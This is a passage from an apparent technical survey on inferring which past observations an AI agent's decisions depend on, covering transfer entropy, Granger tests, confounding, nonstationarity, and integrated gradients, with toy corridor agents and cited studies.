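Since then, researchers have mostly used such quantities to design agents. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) penalizes transfer entropy from the environment to the actions, because sending sensor data to a controller takes bandwidth. A controller that sees the full state of its environment normally needs no memory. With this penalty, the best controller generally also bases its actions on its earlier actions, because information already contained in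 those actions adds nothing to the transfer entropy. A low transfer entropy is therefore poor evidence that an agent has little memory.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, train robots to keep whatever past information says most about the next action. In one task, a robot watches a video in which a cube is either picked up or pushed with a peg, and then has to move a cube in the same way. The scene in front of it looks the same after either video. Writing m_t for the memory and h_t for the full history, they split the useful information into a part the memory keeps and a part it discards:

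I(a_t; h_t | o_t) = I(a_t; m_t | o_t) + I(a_t; h_t | o_t, m_t)

The left side doesn't depend on the memory, so maximising the first term on the right minimises the information lost. Some earlier systems kept the frames whose pixels had changed most. Yu and colleagues object that a change in lighting alters many pixels without affecting what the robot should do, while a button press matters but is barely visible.

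The robots, whose memory held only 64 tokens (small pieces of encoded images), succeeded on 38.6% of attempts across 16 simulated tasks. The best system that compressed its history into learned vectors reached 32.2%, and a robot without memory reached 17.9%. This is encouraging evidence that the quantity identifies useful memories, but it is indirect because training uses a substitute for the information term and success rates don't show which of the 64 tokens a particular action relied on.

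*PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a memory helps a language-model agent's decision with the logarithm of a probability ratio, like the single-moment score above. It compares memory systems by the information gained per token.

### Which observation gets the credit

Memory Lens gives a separate number for each past step, but the corridor agents show that these numbers can be misleading when read as attributions. The table adds an agent that sees two independent cues, at steps 1 and 5, and turns left only if both are "left".

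| Version | Credit to the cue at step 1 | Credit to the cue at step 5 | What the turn relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered cue | 1 bit | No cue | The cue |
| Remembered cue, 10% errors | 0.53 bits | No cue | The cue |
| Wall-hugging | 0 | No cue | Current position |
| Matching cues | 1 bit | 0 | Both cues, jointly |
| Repeated cue | 0 | 1 bit | Both showings, either one sufficient |
| Left only if both say "left" | 0.50 bits | 0.31 bits | Both cues |

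The matching agent's second cue gets no credit because the history is revealed backwards, and the second cue alone doesn't predict the turn. Adding the first cue determines the turn, so the first cue gets the whole bit. When the cue is repeated, the second showing already predicts the turn, so the first gets no credit. Memory Lens would credit the second showing even if the agent had stored only the first. Some methods for language-model agents reveal the history forwards, which would reverse the credit in the last three rows.

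*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem with two coins and averages each step's credit over every possible order of revealing the steps. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each of the matching agent's cues then gets half a bit, but so does each showing of the repeated cue, so the averages can't distinguish an agent that needs both cues from one that needs only one of the two showings.

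Averaging also takes a lot of computation, because ten past steps can be revealed in about 3.6 million orders. Wang and colleagues say this largely limits their method to artificial environments. They use it to describe how much memory a task requires, not to measure what a particular agent remembers. In their eight-step T-maze, for example, the final reward depends on whether the last action matches the first instruction, and the method assigns half a bit to each.

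### The exclusive-or critique

The matching agent follows the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) used two examples of this rule to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information from one series to another.

Their first example has two series. One is a sequence of fair coin flips, and each value of the other is the exclusive or of both series' previous values. Imagine an agent that observes the coin, repeating its last action after heads and switching after tails. Its past actions alone don't help predict the next one, but adding the coin flips determines it, so the transfer entropy from observations to actions is 1 bit. The coin flips alone don't help predict the next action either, and adding the past actions to them provides the same bit. The information comes from the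 coin flips and past actions together, but transfer entropy attributes all of it to the coin flips.

In the second example, two series of coin flips together determine a third, just as the matching agent's cues together determine its turn. The transfer entropy from each coin is zero, although changing either one changes the result. Treating the other coin as known raises each value to 1 bit, and the two values then add up to 2 bits for an outcome that contains only 1.

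The trouble is that conditioning on a variable doesn't simply subtract its influence. It removes information that the variable shares with the input under study, but it can also expose information that appears only when someone knows both. James and colleagues describe this with a four-part split of the information that two inputs give about an output:

I(x₁, x₂; y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information, S is the synergistic information, and U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input. The first input alone gives I(x₁; y) = R + U₁. When the second input is known, the first gives I(x₁; y | x₂) = U₁ + S. Transfer entropy has this second form, so it combines unique and synergistic information and excludes redundant information. The matching agent's bit is entirely synergistic, and the repeated-cue agent's bit is entirely redundant.

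James and colleagues suggested counting only unique information as flow. That would not help with memory, since the matching agent relies on both its cues and would score zero for each. They also noted that unique information had no generally accepted formula. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) later proposed one based on an idea from cryptography. In three simple test systems, each built to have only one kind of dependence, the formula assigned the full bit to the correct kind. Even a perfect split of the repeated cue's information would show only that one cannot tell from the log which showing the agent used.

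Transfer entropy is still valid as a measure of prediction despite the critique. James and colleagues accept it as the reduction in uncertainty about one series given another, and object only to calling that reduction a flow. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) had already described it as a measure of observed correlation rather than of direct effect. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) trace the problem to mutual information, which relates only two variables at a time.

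Redundancy causes milder losses in continuous data, where one variable partly predicts another. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) compares Granger scores with the response that a source produces in a linear system, relative to the noise. With one source and one receiver, the score (here the relative increase in prediction error when the source is left out) equals that response multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the score by 81%. A correlation that high would not be surprising between an agent's actions and a slowly changing observation, because past actions would already reflect most of what the observation contains.

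In the linear systems studied, including more variables never raises the score. In brain scans of ten people, the score was 39% below the estimated response when the calculation accounted only for the receiving region, and 73% below when it also accounted for all the other regions. The estimated response came from a linear model fitted to the same scans, so these figures compare two calculations rather than measure error against a known truth.

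### A test on evolved circuits

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then asked how often circuits combine inputs in ways that transfer entropy handles badly. They first examined all 16 rules that turn two binary inputs into one binary output, treating the inputs as independent fair coins. Transfer entropy is correct for the six rules that depend on one input or neither. It misses the whole bit for exclusive or and its opposite. For the other eight, such as turning left only if both cues point left, the two inputs' transfer entropies add up to 0.62 bits of the output's 0.81.

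They then used simulated evolution to produce small artificial brains, each with 16 on-or-off neurons connected by logic gates with two inputs and one output. Some brains evolved to detect motion from two light sensors at two successive moments, and others to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between two ears. They evolved 100 populations for each task over 10,000 generations and took one of the best brains from each population. Of the 100 brains for each task, 98 detected motion perfectly and 71 localized sound perfectly.

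Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time to find which ones each brain needed. They then used their results for the 16 rules to estimate the errors that those gates would cause. In the average motion-detection brain, transfer entropy would measure 3.31 bits correctly and 1.33 bits incorrectly. For sound localization, the figures were 3.95 and 2.39 bits, so the method's accuracy depends on the task.

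For a more direct test, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every neuron while each brain performed its task and calculated the transfer entropy between every pair. They compared the results with a map of which neurons actually influenced which. To build the map, they traced the wiring and left out gates whose output never changes. They also computed each neuron's next state for all 65,536 combinations of neuron states and excluded inputs that were connected but made no difference, which can happen because several gates can feed the same neuron and mask one another. They still call the map an approximation.

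They counted any transfer entropy above zero as a detected link. A hit is a real link that was detected, and a false alarm is a detected link that was not on the map.

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Brains tested | 98 | 71 |
| Hit rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Average hits per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Average false alarms per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

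False alarms outnumber hits despite their lower rate because real links are rare. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's pairing with itself. The figures imply that only about 9 of these pairs are real links in a typical motion-detection brain. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% among the other 247 produces about 19 false links. Only about a quarter of the links the method reported for motion detection were real, and less than a fifth of those it reported for sound localization were.

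The same arithmetic applies when an investigator searches an agent's history. Suppose 10 of 1,000 past observations affected a decision. At the motion-detection rates, the method would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 76 others. Raising the transfer entropy threshold would remove some false alarms but also some hits.

The missed links came from gates that hide information, such as exclusive or. Some of the false alarms pointed backwards, from a neuron to one that had influenced it, which can happen when a repeating signal creates accidental correlations. More recording would not have fixed these errors, because the brains are deterministic and the recordings already covered every trial. This amounted to 64 snapshots of each motion-detection brain and only 20 of each sound-localization brain.

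In other ways the test was easy, because the neurons had no noise, the recordings included all of them, and the calculation went back only one time step. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami could restrict it to one step because any longer influence has to pass from neuron to neuron, and they had recorded every neuron. An agent's log may contain far more varied data, but it omits the internal steps that carry a memory forward, so the investigator has to test long delays directly.

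### Estimating information from a limited log

Long delays are difficult to test because each additional yes-or-no observation doubles the number of possible histories. The simplest estimate of T, which counts how often each action followed each history, tends to be too high because some actions line up with irrelevant observations by chance.

Suppose an agent turns left or right at random in 100 episodes, so the true T is zero. Since G = 2N ln 2 × T and G follows a chi-squared distribution, the average estimate is (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of possible histories. With 8 histories this is about 0.05 bits. The chi-squared approximation fails when most histories appear only a few times, and the estimates are then much worse. If the log contains 20 irrelevant yes-or-no observations per episode, there are more than a million possible histories, and probably no two of the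 100 episodes will share one. Each history then appears to predict its turn perfectly, so the estimate is about 1 bit even though the agent has no memory.

Dann and colleagues used an entropy estimator that corrects for small counts, but no correction based on counts can help when every full history is unique. Adding the action to a unique history doesn't change any of the counts, so the two entropies that include the full history cancel. The estimate of M_i then equals all the uncertainty about the action that remains once the newer steps are known.

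Working backwards adds another distortion because noise in camera images can make one recent frame enough to identify an episode. That frame then appears to predict the turn perfectly, which leaves nothing to attribute to a cue the agent saw long before. An investigator can reduce the problem by grouping similar images, but has to decide which differences matter before knowing what the agent relied on.

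Shortening the history introduces a different error. As with Granger scores, omitting the wall-hugging agent's first move wrongly credits the cue, and T rises from 0 to 1 bit. Tanaka and colleagues proved that, for the policies they study, leaving out older actions never lowers the transfer entropy. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami expected longer histories to reduce false alarms but cause more misses unless the amount of data also grew. Schreiber had already warned that conditioning on many variables creates immense numerical problems.

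Neural networks avoid counting by learning to treat similar histories alike. Yu and colleagues rely on the fact that any trained policy π gives a lower bound:

I(a_t; m_t | o_t) ≥ E[log π(a_t | o_t, m_t)] + H(a_t | o_t)

E is the average over real episodes. The last term is constant during training, so it doesn't affect what the robot learns to keep. Calculating a result in bits requires estimating that term, usually by training a second network to predict the action from the current observation alone. If the second network predicts badly, the estimate of H(a_t | o_t) is too high, and memory looks more useful than it is. Poor reduced models inflate Granger scores in the same way. Testing both networks on new episodes shows whether they have overfit the log, but it can't show that the second network is as good as possible.

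All these methods also pool data from many moments, which assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same across them.

### When the answer is infinite

Many robots choose a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, and always choose the same one after the same history. For these robots, transfer entropy can be infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so if a robot remembers an angle and later steers by it, the old observation predicts every digit of the action. Schreiber noted that transfer entropy diverges in such cases. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) proved that it is infinite when the action is an exact function of the recorded variables, but the variables other than the old observation leave a continuous range of possible actions.

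This happens only when the remembered quantity is continuous as well as the action. If a robot remembers only whether a cue was left or right, the cue can't supply more than 1 bit, however precisely the robot steers.

Infinite transfer entropy is evidence that a dependence exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. Bian and Bollt compare two rules that add a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first keeps the fractional part of the sum. The second multiplies the sum by 100 before keeping the fractional part, so knowing the inputs to two decimal places gives no information about the result. Both rules have infinite transfer entropy, even though the first passes on much more usable information.

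In practice, computers always return a finite number because they work with limited data and precision. That number may reflect the measurement more than the agent. Adding a little random noise to the output also makes the quantity finite, but Bian and Bollt showed that for one family of rules, the result depended only on the amount of noise, not on how strongly the rule scrambled its input.

They recommend dividing the range into equal bins instead. With 300 bins, a rule that multiplies a uniformly distributed number by d and keeps the fractional part passes on log₂(300/d) bits for the values of d considered here. This is 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 1.6 bits for d = 100, so the method ranks the two correctly. They also conjecture a formula for a wider class of rules, which their simulations support. Halving the bin width adds one bit to both figures, so comparisons make sense only when the bins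 are the same.

The measured information also stays finite when the action is a discrete choice. For example, it is at most 1 bit when a robot chooses which of two trays to return a block to.

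## How confounding and changing conditions mislead methods that use only records

Treating a Granger score or a transfer entropy as evidence of memory assumes that the record includes everything that could link the observation to the action, and that those links stay the same throughout. The first assumption fails if the record omits a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even when neither affects the other. The second fails under nonstationarity, a change over time in the relations between the recorded variables. Either problem can make an agent appear to use a memory it lacks, and nonstationarity can also hide a memory the agent does use.

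### An unrecorded common cause

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the corridor is in the east or west wing of a building. A sign at step 1 and another at the junction should point left in the east wing and right in the west wing, but each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The agent ignores the first sign and follows the second, so it needs no memory.

The two signs agree when both are right, which happens 81% of the time, or both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If the log omits the late sign, the early sign therefore predicts 82% of the turns, and appears to supply:

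1 − H(0.18) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

H(0.18) is the entropy of an event with an 18% chance. Over 100 episodes, 0.32 bits gives a likelihood-ratio statistic G of about 44, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, and collecting more episodes only makes the false conclusion look more certain.

An agent that remembered the early sign and followed it 82% of the time would leave the same record. An investigator can tell the two agents apart by setting the early sign with a separate coin toss in each episode, so that it no longer depends on the wing. The agent without memory then matches the sign half the time and scores 0 bits, while the remembering agent still scores 0.32 bits. Randomizing a cue removes common causes, but the cue can still affect the decision through the world rather than through memory, so it would still predict a wall-hugging agent's turn.

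Recording more also helps, but only a perfect record removes the false score completely:

| Added to the record | Information the early sign appears to supply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 bits |
| The late sign, recorded wrongly 10% of the time | 0.12 bits |
| A separate clue that identifies the wing 90% of the time | 0.09 bits |
| The late sign or the wing, recorded exactly | 0 |

Economists call an indirect clue to a hidden cause a proxy. In *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network*, Meng (2020) gives the example of the ratio of bank deposits to income as a proxy for financial development, and warns that treating a proxy as the confounder itself introduces bias.

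### What a complete log leaves open

An artificial agent reads only the inputs its software gives it, so they can all be recorded, unlike everything that affects an economy or a brain. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a language-model agent's history as its initial input, its own actions and reasoning steps, and everything it receives in return, including tool results and retrieved memories. If a log contains all of this, a hidden condition can affect the next action only through something in the log. In the corridor, the wing affects the turn only through the signs, so a test that includes both signs gives the early one the correct score, zero.

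Redundancy remains a problem even with a complete log. Only episodes in which the two signs disagree show which one the agent follows. The signs disagree in about 18 of every 100 episodes when each is right 90% of the time, in about two when each is right 99% of the time, and in none when both are always right.

Many logs are also less complete than they look. If a log keeps a caption instead of each camera image, and the captions misreport the late sign 10% of the time, the early sign gets 0.12 bits of false credit. A log that keeps only every second step, starting with step 1, includes the early sign but omits the late one at step 10. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, warns that recording a process more slowly than it runs can produce false links and hide real ones.

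The recording rate also interacts with the number of past steps a test uses. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated one signal that affected another about 50 steps later. Granger tests could not reliably detect the influence with fewer than 50 past steps, and a transfer entropy estimate detected it only when the number of steps matched the delay. When they thinned the data and used only five past samples, the Granger test did best roughly when the delay fell within those samples, at rates between one sample kept in 10 and one in 50. Choosing a rate in that range requires knowing the delay, which someone searching for an unknown memory doesn't know.

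Retrieval can also leave a gap in the log. If an agent looks up a note just before it acts and the log omits the note, the omission can have the same effect as the missing late sign. Unlogged randomness only adds noise when the agent makes a fresh draw at each step. But if the agent picks a side at random and keeps the choice in memory, the choice becomes an unrecorded common cause of everything it does later.

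### Why adding the memory state hides the cue

An investigator who can read the agent's recurrent state h_t might add it to the predictors, hoping to expose the influence of the cue. For the remembered-cue agent, the state at the junction already contains the cue and so determines the turn. The cue then has nothing left to add:

I(a_10; o_1 | h_10) = 0

The score is zero for every agent that picks its actions from h_t, whether or not it relies on the cue. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* makes the same point about Granger causality in general. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, X no longer helps predict Z once the past of Y is known.

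Testing the links from cue to state and from state to turn separately doesn't solve the problem, because the state can also hold a cue that the agent never uses. An agent's written reasoning can hide an observation's influence just as its recurrent state can. If a language-model agent writes down which way the sign pointed and the test includes that sentence, the sign itself adds no further information about the turn.

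### When behaviour changes partway through the record

Suppose the cue is equally likely to be left or right, and the agent turns towards it in the first 50 episodes and away from it in the next 50. Within each half, the cue supplies 1 bit of information about the turn. When the halves are pooled, however, the agent turns left half the time after either cue, so the score is 0 bits. The calculation is the same as for the matching agent, except that the second cue is replaced by which half of the record an episode is in.

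Memory Lens gives an unhelpful lower bound of zero here. Dann and colleagues note that when an agent's policy changes, their results apply to the mixture of its policies. An agent that tossed a coin at every junction would produce this mixture without memory, so the bound is correct.

Changing conditions can also create a false score. Suppose the cue is "left" in 90% of the first 50 episodes and 10% of the next 50. The agent ignores the cue, but its left turns also fall from 90% to 10% for some other reason. Within each half, the cue carries 0 bits of information about the turn. In the pooled record, the cue and the turn match 82% of the time, so the cue appears to carry 0.32 bits.

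The score is the same as in the example with two wings, and for the same reason. The half of the record takes the place of the wing, and the cue and the turn each match that half's usual side 90% of the time. The score would also be 0.32 bits if left turns had risen from 10% to 90%, because a cue that matches only 18% of turns is as informative as one that matches 82%. If only the cue or only the turns had changed, the score would be zero.

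A period with its own rule or mix of cues, often called a regime, is therefore a confounder if the record doesn't identify it. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) calls such hidden causes "pseudo confounders" and represents them with an extra variable that gives the time or the data set. Adding a predictor for the first or second half of the record corrects both examples, raising the score from 0 to 1 bit in one and lowering it from 0.32 to 0 bits in the other. The method assumes that every hidden common cause either stays constant within each known data set or changes smoothly with time. The method would not help with the two wings, because a new coin toss picks the wing in every episode.

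### False links between agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly drift affects transfer entropy. They trained agents to play a game in which each one decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. At first, all of the agents' actions were random. The random share fell to 2% by about round 7,800 of 12,000 and stayed there. Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired agents from separate runs, so one agent's actions could not have influenced the other's.

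To check whether a score was larger than chance would produce, they shuffled one agent's actions 200 times and recalculated the score each time. A sound test would wrongly find influence in about 5% of pairs. This test found it in all 2,000 pairs, and in 1,999 of 2,000 pairs from a second game, which rewarded coordination.

Shuffling a whole run spreads its early and late actions evenly, so the shuffled copies have no drift. Both real series drift, and that alone makes their score stand out from the shuffled scores. Dann and colleagues' chance comparison has the same weakness, because it draws replacement actions from the agent's overall mix. This mattered little in their study because their networks had finished training.

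Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed the explanation with simulated coin flips that involved no agents. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs of sequences when the chance of heads drifted in both, but 116 (5.8%) when the chance stayed constant and the overall share of heads was the same. It also flagged every pair in which the chances drifted in opposite directions. Ignoring small scores would not have helped much, because the false scores in the contribution game had a median of 0.012 bits, while some real links between agents playing together scored below 0.008 bits.

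### Where agents produce these changes

The drift in this experiment came from training, mostly from the falling share of random actions but also from learning. When the agents explored at a constant 2% from the start, the test still flagged 23.5% of pairs over the full run, and 44% when the agents were neural networks. A deployed agent's log can have the same problem if its developers update the model while the log is running. Recording the model's version with every action would show when each version was in use.

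An agent can also change its behaviour within an episode while its weights stay fixed. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether the cue points towards a reward or away from it may try a few turns and then use what it found. Its choices follow a single rule given the full history, but the relation between the latest cue and the latest turn changes. This kind of nonstationarity comes from using too little of the history. A test that includes only the latest cue may therefore detect no relation, while one that also includes the earlier rewards can detect the rule.

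When an agent's task changes, its observations and actions change together. An office assistant that handles invoices one week and travel bookings the next will open different files and take different actions each week. Almost anything it sees early in an episode will then predict what it does later, unless the test accounts for the task.

An agent's own actions can also create a correlation between what it observes and what it later decides. Suppose an agent picks a side at random, walks to the wall on that side, sees a coloured panel there, and later turns the same way. The panel's colour predicts the turn even though the agent ignores it. A complete record of the agent's moves solves this problem, because the agent's plans can affect what it observes only through those moves.

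When there are several agents, one can also influence another through feedback. In the contribution game, each agent sees how many others contributed in the previous round, and its own choice goes into the next count. Adding the count to the predictors would therefore remove a real effect of one agent on another. But the agents also share the count as an input, and shared inputs can produce false links between them. An analyst can't tell from a log which of these explains a correlation.

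Papadopoulos and Psannis included agents that ignored everything they observed and whose chance of contributing fell over the run. Over the full run, the ordinary test falsely detected influence from learning agents on these unresponsive agents in 94% of pairs.

### Accounting for time

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several corrections. One discarded the first 8,000 rounds, when most of the drift occurred. Another kept every round but divided the run into 32 blocks and shuffled actions only within each block, so that the shuffled copies drifted in the same way as the real series. A third also shuffled within blocks but added the block number to the predictors. The table gives the share of unconnected pairs that each method wrongly flagged; about 5% is ideal.

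| Correction | Contribution game, one learner per run | Contribution game, four learners per run | Coordination game, four learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Add block number and shuffle within blocks | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

All three greatly reduce an error rate that was near 100%, but none works in every case. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, which was also best at finding weak links. When they made one agent copy another's previous action 4% of the time, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58% for adding the block number and 48.5% for discarding early rounds.

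Shuffling within blocks assumes that little changes inside a block. When the simulated coins drifted fast enough to break this assumption, the method's error rate rose to 31.75%. It can also miss slow influence, because the shuffled copies keep slow patterns. In pairs where an unresponsive agent's slowly changing behaviour could affect a learner, shuffling within blocks detected influence in 43% of cases, while discarding early rounds detected it in 57.5%. An investigator looking for a memory that changes behaviour gradually would therefore have reason to prefer discarding early rounds.

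Another option is to test whether a series is stationary before using it. After removing the early rounds, Papadopoulos and Psannis applied a standard test of whether a series keeps a constant average. In the coordination game, they grouped the runs into sets of six. The error rate was 6.4% for sets in which at least five of the six series passed, and 13.3% for the others.

This check would miss the agent that reverses its rule halfway. Its cues and turns are both fair coin flips throughout, so each series passes on its own even though the relation between them has reversed. Finding the reversal requires testing for a change in how well the cue predicts the turn. Estimating that separately in many short windows leaves few episodes in each, and small samples inflate information scores.

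Comparing many runs at the same moment avoids pooling over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried this with up to 50 runs per comparison and got one false positive in 30 tests in the contribution game and two in 30 in the coordination game. Thirty tests per game are too few to rank this approach against the other methods. An investigator who can run the agent can eliminate drift from training more simply by freezing one version of the model and recording many episodes from it.

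### Adding more variables

Including more series may not make up for a missing common cause. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added one other agent's actions, then two, to the predictors for the agents that never met, the test still flagged all 2,000 pairs both times.

Adding variables to the analysis can even create a false link. Suppose an agent privately tosses a coin, presses a left or right button accordingly, and later turns the same way. A lamp lights if the button matches the cue. The log contains the cue, the lamp and the turn, but not the button press. The cue alone doesn't predict the turn. With the lamp added as a predictor, the two together predict the turn exactly, so the cue scores 1 bit even though the agent never used it. A variable with two causes, such as the lamp, is called a collider, and conditioning on it makes its causes appear related.

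*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo, 2025) proposes a stricter test, c-GC, to deal with this. It keeps a link only if the two variables are related both on their own and after accounting for the other series. The cue in the lamp example fails the first condition, so c-GC correctly rejects it.

But c-GC would also reject both of the matching agent's cues because neither predicts the turn on its own, even though both affect it. The two agents' logs are identical if "lamp on" stands for a second cue of "left" and "lamp off" for "right". One agent uses both recorded observations and the other uses neither, so no analysis of these logs could be right about both agents. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. If the late sign is missing from the log, the early sign passes both parts of the test, so the method keeps the false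 link.

PCMCI is a family of methods that first selects the past variables that seem to matter for each series, then tests each possible link while accounting for those variables. This keeps the number of predictors manageable when the history is long. One version, LPCMCI, can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but it doesn't identify that cause. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes another version, J-PCMCI+, which combines data sets recorded under different conditions and could suit logs from several deployments of one agent.

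In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods for finding causes in time series against 33 kinds of violated assumption, in about 30 million runs. To simulate hidden confounding, they generated data with an extra series that could influence the others, then deleted that series before the analysis. They made each violation worse in steps to see how quickly each method's accuracy fell.

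No method was best against every problem. *Causal-Audit* (2026) summarizes the benchmark as showing that methods based on independence tests, which include PCMCI, tolerate moderate nonstationarity but do worse under hidden confounding. Methods that search for the best-scoring set of links show the opposite pattern. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing which problem affects the log, but Stein and colleagues note that many of the methods' assumptions cannot be verified without knowing the full causal model.

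Some methods use latent-variable models to estimate the missing cause. Meng trained a neural network to infer a hidden confounder from several noisy proxies, then used the inferred values in a Granger test. On partly simulated data, this worked better than using the proxies directly, but Meng reports poor results on fully simulated data. The approach also needs proxies in the log, because if the early sign is the only evidence of the wing, no model can separate the wing's influence from the sign's.

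### Sensitivity to depth as a warning

Adedayo (2026), in *Markovianity-Based Conditioning Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Confounding in Observational Datasets*, suggests looking for signs that a record is incomplete instead of trying to repair it. The method repeats an analysis with one past step, then two, then three, and checks whether the inferred links keep changing. If a few steps of the recorded variables contain everything relevant, adding older steps should make little difference. If something hidden carries information across time, older steps partly reveal it, and false links tend to disappear as the analysis includes more steps.

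Adedayo tested this on simulated series with and without a hidden, smoothly varying influence, ten times per setting. With c-GC, the results stayed nearly constant for simple complete systems and improved with depth when there was a hidden influence. The same pattern was weaker with PCMCI+. Adedayo then analysed nerve cell recordings from four zebrafish larvae. The recordings covered only part of a population of about 1,000 cells. c-GC found 14% to 42% fewer links with two past steps than with one, and adding further steps changed the number less.

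A hidden confounder is only one possible cause of the warning. Adedayo notes that nonstationarity, measurement error, slow sampling or too few past steps could produce the same pattern. An agent's memory makes the warning harder to interpret, because memory is itself a hidden process that carries information across time. For the remembered-cue agent, the link from the cue appears only when the analysis reaches nine steps back. The results change with depth because the agent remembers, not because the record is confounded. Adedayo advises starting at a depth that covers the longest expected delay, which is hard to do when that delay is what is being investigated.

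Stable results can also be wrong. In the corridor with two wings, when the log omits the late sign, the early sign scores 0.32 bits at every depth that includes it. Adding older steps doesn't change this score, because they contain no other clue to the wing.

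## Integrated gradients and sensitivity across time steps

An investigator who has the agent's network can examine its memory use directly instead of inferring it from a log. They can calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to any past observation, which measures how the output responds to a small change in that observation. The gradient is zero for an early sign that the network ignores, however well the sign predicts the turn. But questions about memory usually concern large changes, such as replacing a cue of "left" with "right". Integrated gradients is a widely used method of extending gradients to such changes.

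### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Let x be the list of all numbers in the agent's history, and let F(x) be the probability the policy gives to the action under study. The gradient for one number, ∂F/∂x_i, is the slope of F as x_i changes while everything else stays fixed.

The slope can be zero even for an input that decided the action. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Policies that choose confidently have the same problem. Suppose the remembered-cue agent turns left with probability

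F = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

where x is +1 for a "left" cue, −1 for "right" and 0 for a blank. After "left", the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is only about 0.0005, so the gradient suggests that the cue hardly matters.

Integrated gradients adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline, a reference input such as a blank, to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

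Here x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, every number in the history moves from its baseline value to its real one in the same proportion. The slope of the agent's policy is steep near the blank, and the cue's attribution comes to 0.5, the amount by which the cue raised the probability of turning left.

The attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference in output, F(x) − F(x′). To see why, let g(α) be the output at point α on the path. Each input moves at a rate of x_i − x′_i, so the chain rule of calculus gives:

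g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this equality completeness. It requires F to be continuous, so F should be the probability of an action rather than the chosen action, which jumps from "left" to "right".

The total depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a "right" cue instead of a blank, the attribution to the "left" cue is nearly 1 instead of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Agents often have no such input. In the corridor, a blank cue leaves the agent equally likely to turn either way. In other environments, a blank observation can be informative.

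Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by showing that it satisfies several axioms, and argued that no other method of its type does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of axioms that each single the method out. Such axioms take the baseline as given, so the investigator still has to choose it.

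### Running the calculation through memory

To apply the method to a recurrent network, the investigator treats the whole episode as one input. A network that has run for 1,000 steps becomes a very deep network with 1,000 copies of the same weights, each receiving one observation. The investigator picks m evenly spaced points between the baseline history and the real one. At each point, the network reads the blended history from the first step and gives a probability for the action. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, then works back from that probability to every earlier observation. The attribution is approximately:

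IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k [∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)]

One backward pass computes the gradients for all past inputs, so scoring a thousand old observations takes no more passes than scoring one. An observation usually consists of many numbers, each with its own score. The observation's score is the sum of these scores, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

Context memory is simpler because the history is already the network's input. If the history is text, the gradients apply to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text. A point halfway along the path then doesn't correspond to any word.

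Integrated gradients usually cannot be calculated through stored memory. An agent that writes a note and retrieves it later makes discrete choices of words and records, and ordinary gradients do not pass through those choices. The retrieved note can get credit, but the observation that prompted it gets none. Gradients also stop at the environment, so for the wall-hugging agent, the credit goes to the wall. Integrated gradients therefore applies to the memory effect and does not measure the total effect.

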